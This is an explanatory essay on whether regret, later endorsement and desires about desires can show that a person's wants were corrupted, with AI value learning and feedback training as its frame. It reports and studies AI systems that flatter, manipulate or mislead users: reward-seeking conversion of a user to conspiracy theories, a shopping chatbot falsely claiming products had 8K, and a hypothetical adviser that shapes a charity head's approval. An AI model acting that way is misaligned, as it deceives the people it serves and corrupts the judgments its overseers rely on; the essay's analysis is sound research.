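# Regret, later endorsement and second-order desires as evidence that a person's wants have been corrupted

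## Corrupted wants and the three signals that might reveal them

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to have a machine infer what a person values from their behaviour, statements and feedback. The machine's principal is the person or body whose wants it has to serve. Value learning assumes that the principal's wants are worth serving as they stand, but sometimes they may not be. Manipulation, flattery, dependence on someone else's judgment and the experience of holding power can all shape what people want. A want is corrupted when an influence has produced or distorted it in a way that undermines others' reasons to act on it for the person, though people disagree about what counts as undermining.

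One proposed way for a machine, or anybody, to tell whether a person's wants have been corrupted is to consult her own judgments: what she later regrets, what she approves of when she looks back, and what she wishes she wanted. This is appealing because it lets her, rather than an engineer, judge her wants. But an influence strong enough to change what she wants may also change how she judges that want.

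### How a distorted want gets into the machine

A value-learning system needs some assumption about how choices relate to wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, under which a person is more likely to make a choice $c$ the more good she expects from it:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

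Here $U(c)$ is the value to her of what follows from the choice, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when $\beta = 0$, and her chance of picking the best option approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. The algorithm uses only her choices to infer the $U$ that best explains them. The result serves as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions and stands in for what she wants. Chatbot developers do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, an algorithm fits a reward model to the comparisons, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly.

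This model allows only for random mistakes. A want created by flattery instead produces steady choices, and the steadier they are, the more value the algorithm assigns to whatever flattery led her to choose. More observations of the same kind won't help. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that nobody can learn both how rational a person is and what she prefers from observation without a normative assumption, meaning a premise about which behaviour or statements reveal her real values.

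The problem gets worse when the machine itself changes what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy case in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating such material and scores the first dose at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every further dose at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is therefore to convert him. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system takes his approval at each moment at face value.

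Real ratings show some sign of the same pull. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sorted conversations with the chatbot Claude by their potential to leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. In data from users who had sent feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline. However, a language model did the sorting, and a thumbs-up records only how the user felt about the conversation at the time. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the pattern could reflect a robust human desire to defer, in which case the ratings may accurately reflect what these users want.

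### Wei Dai's human safety problems

The worry took its present shape in two posts by Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety. LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, dates the posts to 13 and 16 December 2018 on its *Human-AI Safety* page. Dai started from two familiar weaknesses of machine-learning systems: they fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to fool them, and under distributional shift, when the inputs stop resembling the data they learned from. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of either weakness. People formed their moral judgment in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range it might give nearly random answers. Dai called such failures "human safety problems".

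An AI could corrupt its principal's values while sincerely trying to help. It might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up. It might offer them pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist, as in a stronger version of video game addiction. When it searches for whatever a person likes most, it is in effect also searching for inputs that exploit flaws in what makes her like things. If she asks for moral arguments, it might give her ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

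Dai's other concern was deliberate corruption by AIs that serve somebody else. Attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure success, by checking whether the target has accepted the new values, and this makes it easy to train an AI for the task. Defenders have to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to write that distinction down. A reliable test for corrupted wants would give defenders much of what they lack.

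One reader thought the analogy with machine learning was weak because humans can reason explicitly and should notice when a quick intuition is wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, but replied that both can err in the same direction, and doubted that the check would hold against someone or something much more persuasive than another human. Another reader distrusted reflection more than instinct, because someone reasoning from a grand theory of society may conclude that a whole class of people should be killed, even though it feels wrong. Dai answered that instincts are also learned from a narrow set of cases. Both sides argued by analogy, and Dai offered no measurements. But any test for corrupted wants must take a position on the question they raised, which is whether careful thought repairs a person's values or can also corrupt them.

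### A changed want and a corrupted want

Another participant in that discussion asked how a value system could be wrong by its own standards if the aim is to serve whatever values a person now has. Dai had no formal reply, only the intuition that random behaviour in very unfamiliar situations shouldn't count as someone's real values.

Most changes in what people want are nothing to worry about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways in which preferences change: people learn facts, learn what they enjoy, reflect, drift, or adapt to a narrow range of options, which produces "adaptive preferences". People also change their preferences on purpose, as when someone practises an art in order to come to appreciate it. An observer can establish that a want has changed by comparing what the person wanted at two different times, but calling the want corrupted adds the claim that something was wrong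 with the change.

Franklin and colleagues similarly distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. It is hard to tell these apart by looking only at the change itself. Carroll and colleagues show this with Bob's case by keeping every number the same and changing only the story around the numbers. Under some of the new stories, the influence seems desirable to the reader, even though the case is formally identical.

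### What the person's own judgments consist of

A first-order desire is a desire for something other than a desire, such as wanting a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. The distinction is best known from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who based an account of free will on it in 1971. Second-order desires can be as ordinary as wanting to want to concentrate on one's work, an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider distinguishes a more specific attitude, the second-order volition, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act.

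Writers on AI usually call second-order desires meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who find racist or sexist instincts in themselves and want to be rid of them. They also add the preference-change preference, which concerns how a want comes about. A person may be content with what she wants and still object to how she came to want it, for instance because somebody used subliminal techniques on her.

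Regret is the feeling or judgment that one chose wrongly. Machine learning uses the word in an unrelated sense, for the gap between the reward an algorithm collected and the reward the best available strategy would have collected.

Retrospective endorsement is the opposite of regret. A person looks back on a choice, or on a change in what she wants, and approves of it, perhaps quickly and without much thought. Reflective endorsement is approval that she gives, or would give, after careful thought. If the approval is hypothetical, someone must specify the conditions under which she does the thinking. These usually include full information, enough time and freedom from pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that the choice of conditions itself expresses meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional and caught up in events, and they would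 not choose calm, fully informed reflection as the conditions.

These judgments appear in ordinary use of AI, but unevenly. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate group of about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs, and most continued to believe them. The absence of stated regret is weak evidence either way, because the method could detect only regret voiced in the same conversation and would miss a user who regretted a message the following week without telling the chatbot.

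### The head of a charity

The rest of the argument can use one example, a woman who runs a night-shelter charity. Six months ago she began to use an AI adviser for budgets and letters, and she often argued with it. Now she wants to leave every hard decision to it, such as which shelter to close, whether to accept a donor's conditions, and whether to dismiss a manager who has worked there for twenty years.

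The charity head's want has changed, but whether it is corrupted is open. Deferring to someone isn't a symptom by itself. As Sharma and colleagues point out, children properly defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they hand over authority. But the same study also found users who told the AI that it knew better than they did and asked its permission for basic decisions. The charity head might resemble either group.

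Suppose a year goes by. She could then be in any of four states.

She may regret it. She has taken the decisions back and thinks that she should never have let them go.

She may still want to hand over each decision as it comes, and do so, but wish she wanted to make it herself instead.

She may be glad because she has learned something. She kept a record of her own past decisions, compared it with the adviser's, and found that the adviser did better on staffing and money. She spent the time she saved on the people in the shelters, who were the reason she took the job.

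Or she may be glad because the adviser shaped how she feels. Whenever she had doubts, it praised her for being mature enough to delegate. It also made her earlier decisions out to be worse than they were. After a year of this she is sincerely glad, but for reasons the adviser gave her.

| Her state | Does she still want to delegate? | Does she wish she wanted otherwise? | Her verdict, looking back |
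|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful | No | No | It was a mistake |
| Divided | Yes | Yes | Uneasy |
| Glad through learning | Yes | No | She is glad |
| Glad through shaping | Yes | No | She is glad |

The last two rows match in every column. The approval in the bottom row is a captured endorsement, meaning that the same influence produced both the want and her approval of it. A value-learning system that watches her choices can't tell the two cases apart. If she leaves a decision to the adviser nine times out of ten, the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ assigns delegating a value $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units, higher than deciding herself in both cases. Asking her doesn't help much either, since both times she sincerely says yes and her second-order desires agree with her first-order ones. An afternoon of careful thought might expose the shaping, or the adviser might have shaped how she thinks about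 it too.

The difference is how she came to be glad. Even that difference is clearer in the example than it would be in real life, where an adviser could easily be better than she is at budgets and also flatter her.

### Four positions, and a loaded word

Four views compete over what a person's judgments can show about whether her wants have been corrupted. On the first, the best evidence is whether she later regrets or approves of the want. On the second, the evidence lies in her desires about her desires, and the suspect want is the one she wishes she didn't have. On the third, an endorsement counts only if it came about in the right way, so we have to examine its history before giving it any weight. On the fourth, her attitudes can't settle the matter, and the standard lies outside them, for example in her welfare or, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose for AI systems, in the norms that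 a good assistant ought to meet.

Whether a want counts as corrupted depends on which of these views one holds. The woman whose gladness the adviser shaped has no complaint, but someone who judges wants by their history will still call hers corrupted. Someone who judges by her desires about her desires finds no conflict in her and has no obvious ground for using the word. The two could agree on every fact about her year with the adviser and still disagree about whether there is any corruption for a signal to detect.

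## The case for trusting a person's later verdict

When the charity head decided to leave every hard decision to her AI adviser, she had to guess how it would turn out. A year later she knows which shelter closed and where the people in it went, what the charity gave up to meet the donor's conditions, and how the staff took the manager's dismissal. She can now judge the decision by its results. That is the main reason to treat her regret as a sign of a mistake, and her approval as a sign that delegating served her well.

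Besides drawing on more information, the later verdict still belongs to the person whose charity and life it is, so nobody has to bring in an outside standard of what she ought to want. She is also harder to mislead with a forecast by then. An adviser can make a decision sound better than it is, but has much less control over how many people sleep outside that winter, and a rosy forecast no longer sways her once she has seen the number. Regret is awkward to admit, because most people would rather think well of their own choices. When she says she was wrong, she speaks against her own interest, which suggests she is sincere. Her approval lacks that sign of sincerity, so someone who holds this view could sensibly trust her regret more than her approval. All of this assumes that regret follows real mistakes fairly closely, which psychologists can test.

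### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

A machine that ignores a person's verdicts and learns only from what she does can't work out what she wants without a normative assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*.

They split a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation by how much she values it. The planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, ignorance, forgetfulness and bias. Her behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives what she does in each situation. Put together:

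$$p(R) = \pi$$

The machine can observe only $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that it already knows $\pi$ perfectly and can predict everything she will do. Even then, every possible reward function $R$ fits, because some planner turns $R$ into exactly her behaviour. The planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is proves this.

Suppose the charity head hands every decision to the adviser. She would behave the same way in three different cases. She may want well-run shelters and have correctly judged that the adviser runs them better. She may want to decide for herself, but flattery has distorted her judgment. Or she may want the shelters to fail, but always make choices that prevent it.

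Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation, but here that makes things worse, because the absurd explanations tend to be the simplest. A realistic planner needs a long description of how people make mistakes, while the planner that ignores its input needs only a record of her behaviour. Anyone with a sensible account of her can also make a perverse one, hardly any longer, by flipping two signs, so that she wants the opposite of everything and always picks what she wants least. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity won't in general distinguish a reasonable reward function from its exact negative.

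They also worked out how badly a machine could do if it acted on a wrong guess. Their measure is regret in the machine-learning sense, a policy's shortfall from the best one. For a policy $\pi$ that the machine might follow in a new environment $M'$, let $\mathrm{Reg}(M', \pi)$ be this shortfall under whichever reward function makes it largest. Then:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M', \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(M', \pi')$$

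Suppose the best possible score by her values is 1 and the worst is −1. A policy that scores $v$ by those values scores $-v$ if her values are the exact opposite. It falls short of the best by $1 - v$ in the first case and $1 + v$ in the second, and at least one of these is 1 or more. So even the most careful policy can't guarantee a shortfall below 1, which is half the largest possible shortfall of 2. Watching her doesn't lower that limit, because her behaviour fits both sets of values.

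Despite the theorem, researchers can infer preferences from behaviour with some success if they also make assumptions about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case in which Evans and colleagues simulated diners walking around a small grid of vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and donut stores. Some of the diners let a nearby donut store divert them from their long-term plans. The inference worked decently, but the researchers had allowed only six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational. Even so, some results left open whether the diner chose very noisily or was naive about their own inconsistency. Restricting the planners to six kinds ruled out explanations that the observations couldn't. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

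### Regret as the missing assumption

Saying "I shouldn't have done that" is one more piece of behaviour. If the machine just adds it to the record, the theorem still applies, and a perverse planner can explain the statement as easily as it explains any other action. Regret helps only if somebody decides in advance to treat it as evidence of what the person wants.

Armstrong proposed the normative assumption that feelings and expressions of regret carry information about a person's true reward function. Without this assumption, two planner-reward pairs that predict the same behaviour keep the same relative odds however much the machine observes. Under the assumption, a machine that sees regret raises the odds of the pairs in which the person really did lose something she valued. The designer can get the same effect by adjusting the odds before any observation, though one method is sometimes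 easier to compute than the other.

People already reason about each other like this. *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong's follow-up post, gives the example of anchoring, in which people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. Nearly everyone calls this a bias, and nobody claims that people value paying prices close to random numbers. Suppose instead that the seller publicly insults one buyer and compliments another, and the insulted buyer offers less. Most people would call that rational. In both cases the offer changes because of something other than the product. People distinguish the bias from the value by relying on a shared view of what matters to people, which isn't contained in the offers.

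The same post distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about an action. Someone who regrets how things turned out shows that she values roughly the opposite of what she got. Someone who regrets her own action, and says she knew it was the wrong decision when she made it, also shows that her planner went wrong. This distinction matters for corrupted wants because the charity head could be sorry that the donor went bankrupt even if she wanted the right thing and had bad luck. If she is sorry that she ever wanted to stop deciding, her regret is about the want itself.

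Armstrong holds that a normative assumption is part of the definition of what a person values, because no observation could show it to be correct or incorrect. A second thermometer can reveal an error in the first, but on Armstrong's account nothing can check the use of regret in this way. People can only judge for themselves whether regret gives them a good definition. Regret therefore becomes evidence about a person's values once people have agreed to count it, and anyone who thinks it detects a fact that was already there needs a further argument.

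### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong tested the assumption on a deliberately tiny case. Someone receives a present, which is equally likely to be a sword or an iPhone. She always says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the iPhone.

Four numbers describe what she might value:

- $\alpha$ is how much more she values getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
- $\beta$ is how much she likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever she got.
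- $\gamma$ is how much more (or less) she likes saying "happy" when she got the sword.
- $\delta$ is the same for the iPhone.

At this stage her words are only actions, with no meaning attached. Saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" gains her $\beta + \gamma$ after a sword and $\beta + \delta$ after an iPhone. Armstrong allows only two planners, a fully rational one that always picks the better option and a fully anti-rational one that always picks the worse.

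If she is rational, her behaviour requires that $\beta + \gamma > 0$ and $\beta + \delta < 0$. If she is anti-rational, both inequalities reverse. The number $\alpha$ appears in neither condition, because she doesn't choose the present. Her behaviour therefore gives no information about which present she would rather have, and four kinds of person fit it equally well.

| Planner | Would rather have | What she wants to tell people | What happens | With the regret assumption |
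|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | The truth | She tells the truth | Possible |
| Rational | iPhone | A lie | She lies | Ruled out |
| Anti-rational | Sword | A lie | She tries to lie and blurts out the truth | Possible |
| Anti-rational | iPhone | The truth | She tries to be honest and says the opposite | Ruled out |

If we also assume that her expressed regret is accurate, then $\alpha > 0$, because she says she is unhappy when she gets the iPhone and so must value the sword more. This removes two rows. The machine can now infer which present she prefers, which it could not have done from any amount of watching her.

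But the regret assumption does not rule out an anti-rational person, who always picks the worse option. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = -1$ and $\delta = 1$. This woman wants the sword and also wants to lie about it. When the sword arrives, she would gain by claiming to be unhappy, so she says that she is happy. Her statement is true, though she did not intend it to be, and she therefore satisfies the regret assumption.

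Armstrong next gives her some influence over which present she gets. If she says she is happy with the sword, she looks rational if she tried to get it and anti-rational if she tried to avoid it. But she is now making two decisions, what to pursue and what to say, and she might be rational about one and perverse about the other. For example, she might be good at getting swords and hopeless at lying. Such a split planner takes longer to describe than one that is rational throughout, so a preference for simplicity now favours the rational planner, though it was no help before anyone made an assumption about regret. If researchers repeat the experiment in many variants and her actions keep matching her stated wishes, the machine can conclude that she is most likely rational.

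### Politeness, context and the regret-minimiser

Armstrong didn't think this settled the matter. Someone who unwraps an iPhone in front of a beloved but formal relative will say she is happy whatever she feels. Someone else who seems to be complaining about the iPhone may mean a different present. To make the dismissal easier to bear, the charity head could tell the manager she dismissed that she regrets it, then tell her trustees an hour later that she doesn't.

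The obvious fix, trusting regret in some contexts and ignoring it in others, undermines the preference for simplicity, which could pick out the rational reading only while the regret assumption was itself simple. Once the assumption has a long list of exceptions for relatives, trustees and dismissed managers, the machine must again separate complicated noise from real values. Armstrong still thought that the weaker claim, that stated regret is often correct, helps somewhat.

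He also warned that designers must balance regret against other normative assumptions, or they will build a regret-minimiser. Such a machine could steer the charity head away from any decision she might later regret, or keep her from finding out what became of the people in the closed shelter. It would also have an incentive to change her later self so that she regrets less.

To deal with the problem of context, he proposed asking people whether the regret they had just expressed, or regret someone else had expressed, was likely to be real. If the machine takes their answers as correct, it builds up a more detailed picture of when regret counts. He also mentioned looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body, but didn't develop the idea.

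The follow-up post contains a good objection to this remedy. To learn to discount insincere statements, a machine needs a collection of statements that people have labelled as sincere or insincere, and making one is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". A person who misleads others when she says "I am not racist" can mislead them again when she vouches for the statement. If other people do the labelling, their own biases affect how they judge hers. *Normative assumptions* offers a partial solution, in which people first pick the emotions and the stories about themselves that they consider important, then train the machine to recognise these. The machine interprets what people say and asks its own questions only after this training. Armstrong admits that this is still humans answering questions, and thinks only that some ways of asking are more stable than others. The problem is harder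 for a corrupted want than for a polite lie, because a polite person knows that she is being polite and can say so in private, while the charity head whose gladness the adviser shaped would vouch for it sincerely.

### Letting people see the outcome first

A machine's trainers can also use later verdicts by changing when they ask for feedback. In ordinary training from human feedback, people rate an answer soon after they read it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such a rating is a forecast. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice about televisions doesn't yet know whether the television will suit her, so she rates how well she expects it to suit her, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. Training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

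They write the two kinds of feedback as two averages. In slightly simplified notation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[EU(s; \theta)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[EU(s; \theta)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as whether the television has the resolution she needs. $EU(s; \theta)$ is how well things will go for her from there, given her preferences $\theta$. Foresight and hindsight differ only in where $s$ comes from, which is $b$, her beliefs after talking to the chatbot, in the first case and $P$, a model of the world that the conversation hasn't affected, in the second.

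Making people live through bad purchases to collect better ratings would be slow and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. A language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. A world model then generates the result of that decision, and an evaluator uses the result to rate the conversation. The world model may be wrong about a product, such as a television, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by influencing them.

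They trained small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the world. In each round, the chatbot could see the full facts about three options, but the customer couldn't. The true utility of a purchase was −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scored 0. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. Under hindsight training, both rose. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the options had it. The model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two did, while the model trained on hindsight said that none did.

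The researchers then recruited 200 people for an online study of the shopping task. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

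| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally (first column) until they learned what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility, so anyone with only those ratings would not have known that something was wrong. This strongly supports the claim that later verdicts can reveal problems that earlier ones miss.

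This supports only a narrow version of the claim, though. The researchers told each participant what to want. Nobody could talk a participant out of needing 8K resolution, because the requirement came with the task. The same requirement determined both the true utility and the news that prompted people to return the item. With so clear a standard, regret was almost certain to track mistakes. The formulas have the same limit, because $\theta$, her preferences, is identical in both. In hindsight, she replaces beliefs that the chatbot may have distorted with facts it hasn't distorted, but she judges those facts by the preferences she has. Suppose the charity head's adviser told her that closing a shelter wouldn't put anyone on the street. She would learn from a winter's figures that this was wrong. But if the adviser had taught her to care more about tidy accounts than about who sleeps outside,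 she would see the same figures and approve of the closure.

Liang and colleagues note a different limitation, which is that a simple simulation may miss causes and effects that unfold over many stages. Running a charity for a year involves causes and effects of this kind. They also tested whether the honesty carried over to other tasks. On a standard benchmark, the hindsight model was somewhat better than the original at avoiding invented facts. On a measure of sycophancy, which is close to the flattery people worry about in advisers, the hindsight model scored 0.667, the original 0.685 and the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700. Lower scores are better, but the differences are small.

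### Thinking before judging

A person can also reach a better verdict by thinking harder, without waiting for events. This is reflective rather than retrospective endorsement, and the hope is similarly that the considered judgment will correct the quick one. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system around the idea that people facing a new question often have to construct a preference because they don't already have one.

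In their first study, 21 university participants watched simulated agents pick apples on a small grid, where each agent owned an orchard, and judged whether one of the agents behaved "respectfully". The system chose a varied set of examples and asked each participant to comment on them. A language model then guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others she might consider. She replied, and could revise her earlier comments if her view had changed. Next, the system showed her an example for which its prediction was uncertain and asked her to explain her judgment. A language model then read the whole conversation, which served as her personal reward model, and predicted how she would judge new cases. A second study used the same procedure with nine participants and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

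Blair and colleagues compared this reflective version with one that collected judgments and explanations but held no reflective conversation. In the first study, the reflective version predicted participants' judgments with a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for the other version. In the second, the figures were 65% and 53%, though with nine participants the estimated gain ranged from 4 to 27 points. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels reached 79% in the second study, so reflection wasn't always the best use of a participant's time.

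The gain is real, but it has two possible explanations. Reflection may have helped people express what they already valued. It may also have changed what they valued. Participants labelled the test cases after their conversation with the system, so a high score means that the model predicted their judgements as they stood after the conversation. The interviews suggest that some change did occur. Several participants reconsidered their idea of respect after seeing the features the system proposed, while at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflective dialogue, and in a task about apples on a grid it probably is. The charity head also reflects in conversation with a machine that suggests considerations to her. An accuracy score of this kind would be just as high whether the suggestions were good or self-serving, provided that she accepted them.

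### Endorsement on reflection in Claude's constitution

Anthropic includes a test of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how it wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave. The company tells Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance on itself where this isn't in a person's genuine interest. It then gives the test: a form of reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it after thinking it over.

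Someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn how to write it, and relying on Claude for it is fine. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

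The word "would" makes this test different from the others, because Claude has to predict a verdict that nobody has given and perhaps nobody ever will. Armstrong's machine works from regret that somebody has expressed, and buyers in the online study learned how their pretend purchase had turned out before they chose to keep or return it. The passage also leaves open the conditions for that reflection, including whether the person reflects alone or with Claude. Those conditions don't matter for someone who wants a script that renames some files, but they could change the answer for someone who has handed over the running of a charity.

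It is also uncertain how far the test governs Claude's behaviour. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that Claude won't necessarily follow what is in the constitution every time.

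Anthropic doesn't rely on endorsement alone. In the same part of the constitution, it also asks Claude to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing and to draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. It counts flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If the charity head kept records and found that the adviser decides better than she does, on reflection she would endorse relying on the adviser, and her reliance would pass the endorsement test. If she still delegates but wishes she didn't want to, it fails. But if a year of praise has made her glad to delegate, she might well endorse that too, after careful thought. Even then, the constitution's rule against flattery gives Claude a reason to object to how the adviser treated her.

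## The case for trusting desires about desires

The charity head who still hands over every hard decision, but wishes she didn't want to, may have nothing to regret yet, because the shelter is still open and the manager still has a job. But she already objects to wanting to hand decisions over, and a machine could ask her about it today. If second-order desires are the best guide, her objection is the sign that the want is corrupted.

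The view draws on Frankfurt's 1971 essay, which Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014) cite as its classic source in *Desires and Beliefs*. Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures that have desires because they care which of their desires moves them. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) described the ability behind this. People can be caught up in a feeling while watching it as if from a distance, then approve or disapprove of what they notice.

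### Three addicts

Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act. A second-order volition is therefore a desire that a certain desire move one to act, which is more than wanting to have that desire. He gives the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients. The doctor doesn't want to act on the craving, and may even arrange beforehand that he can't get the drug. A machine that gave him a dose because he said he wanted to want it would have misunderstood him.

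Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist it.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain, but he always takes the drug. Both desires are literally his, but by siding with the desire to refrain, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore say, without contradicting himself, that the force that makes him take the drug isn't his.

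The wanton doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may feel the same conflict, and he may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults are wanton to varying degrees.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug even if he didn't want the craving to move him. The philosopher Scanlon calls it only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. But Frankfurt holds that the addict takes the drug freely because he has made the craving his own, and allows that this might be true even if someone else had deliberately addicted him.

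On Frankfurt's theory, a want is a person's own when she wants it to move her to act. Frankfurt was explaining freedom and responsibility, and calling a disowned want corrupted goes a step further. The step is natural, because a person's wanting something usually gives others a reason to help her get it, and she removes much of that reason when she disowns the want.

### A test that need not wait for regret

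All three addicts take the drug whenever the craving comes. A value-learning system that only watched them would conclude that each man values the drug above everything he gives up for it. It could tell them apart by asking each man whether he wants the craving to determine what he does.

The charity head can regret dismissing the manager only after the manager has gone, but she has the wish not to delegate at the same time as the want to delegate, so the adviser could ask her about that wish before drafting the letter. Her answer would also be about the want itself, whereas regret may only be about bad luck.

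The test gives no result for a wanton, however, and most people are wanton about many of their desires. Few have asked themselves whether they want to like the music they like. If a machine asks them, the question may create the attitude it was meant to uncover. As with regret, the designers must also decide in advance to count the answers as evidence of value.

A smoker who says she would rather not want cigarettes may say so only because she thinks it is the right thing to say. Her words would be stronger evidence that she has this second-order desire if she gave something up to act on it.

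### Phone users who could limit themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people a chance to do that in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) gives the number of participants as 1,933. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

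A randomly chosen group of participants could use an app to set a daily time limit for each of the other apps on their phones. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases a user who hit a limit couldn't immediately override it. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use of the tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

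In a separate random draw, some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During those weeks they used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a 39% drop. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. So part of people's desire to use their phones on any given day came from their earlier use.

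Allcott and colleagues put both effects into a model. Let $x_t$ be someone's use in period $t$ and $p_t$ its price. Past use builds up a habit $s_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t), \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

Before the period begins, she values her use at $u_t(x_t; s_t, p_t)$. When the moment comes, she chooses as if its value were

$$u_t(x_t; s_t, p_t) + \gamma x_t, \qquad \gamma \ge 0$$

The number $\gamma$ measures temptation. When the researchers set it to zero in the fitted model, predicted use fell by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. The predicted fall is larger than the 22 minutes they observed because using the phone less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The 31% estimate depends on modelling assumptions, such as a straight-line relation between price and use, and on data from volunteers early in the coronavirus pandemic.

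The experiment makes it hard to dismiss second-order desires as mere talk. Many participants set limits on themselves, as an unwilling addict would if he could. But setting a limit doesn't require a desire about desires. A person may set one simply because she wants to spend tomorrow evening reading. The model also assumes which of her attitudes is right, because it treats what she thinks beforehand as her value and the extra $\gamma x_t$ as a mistake. Her choices would fit equally well with the opposite reading, that she knows what she enjoys while she is enjoying it and was too strict when she planned.

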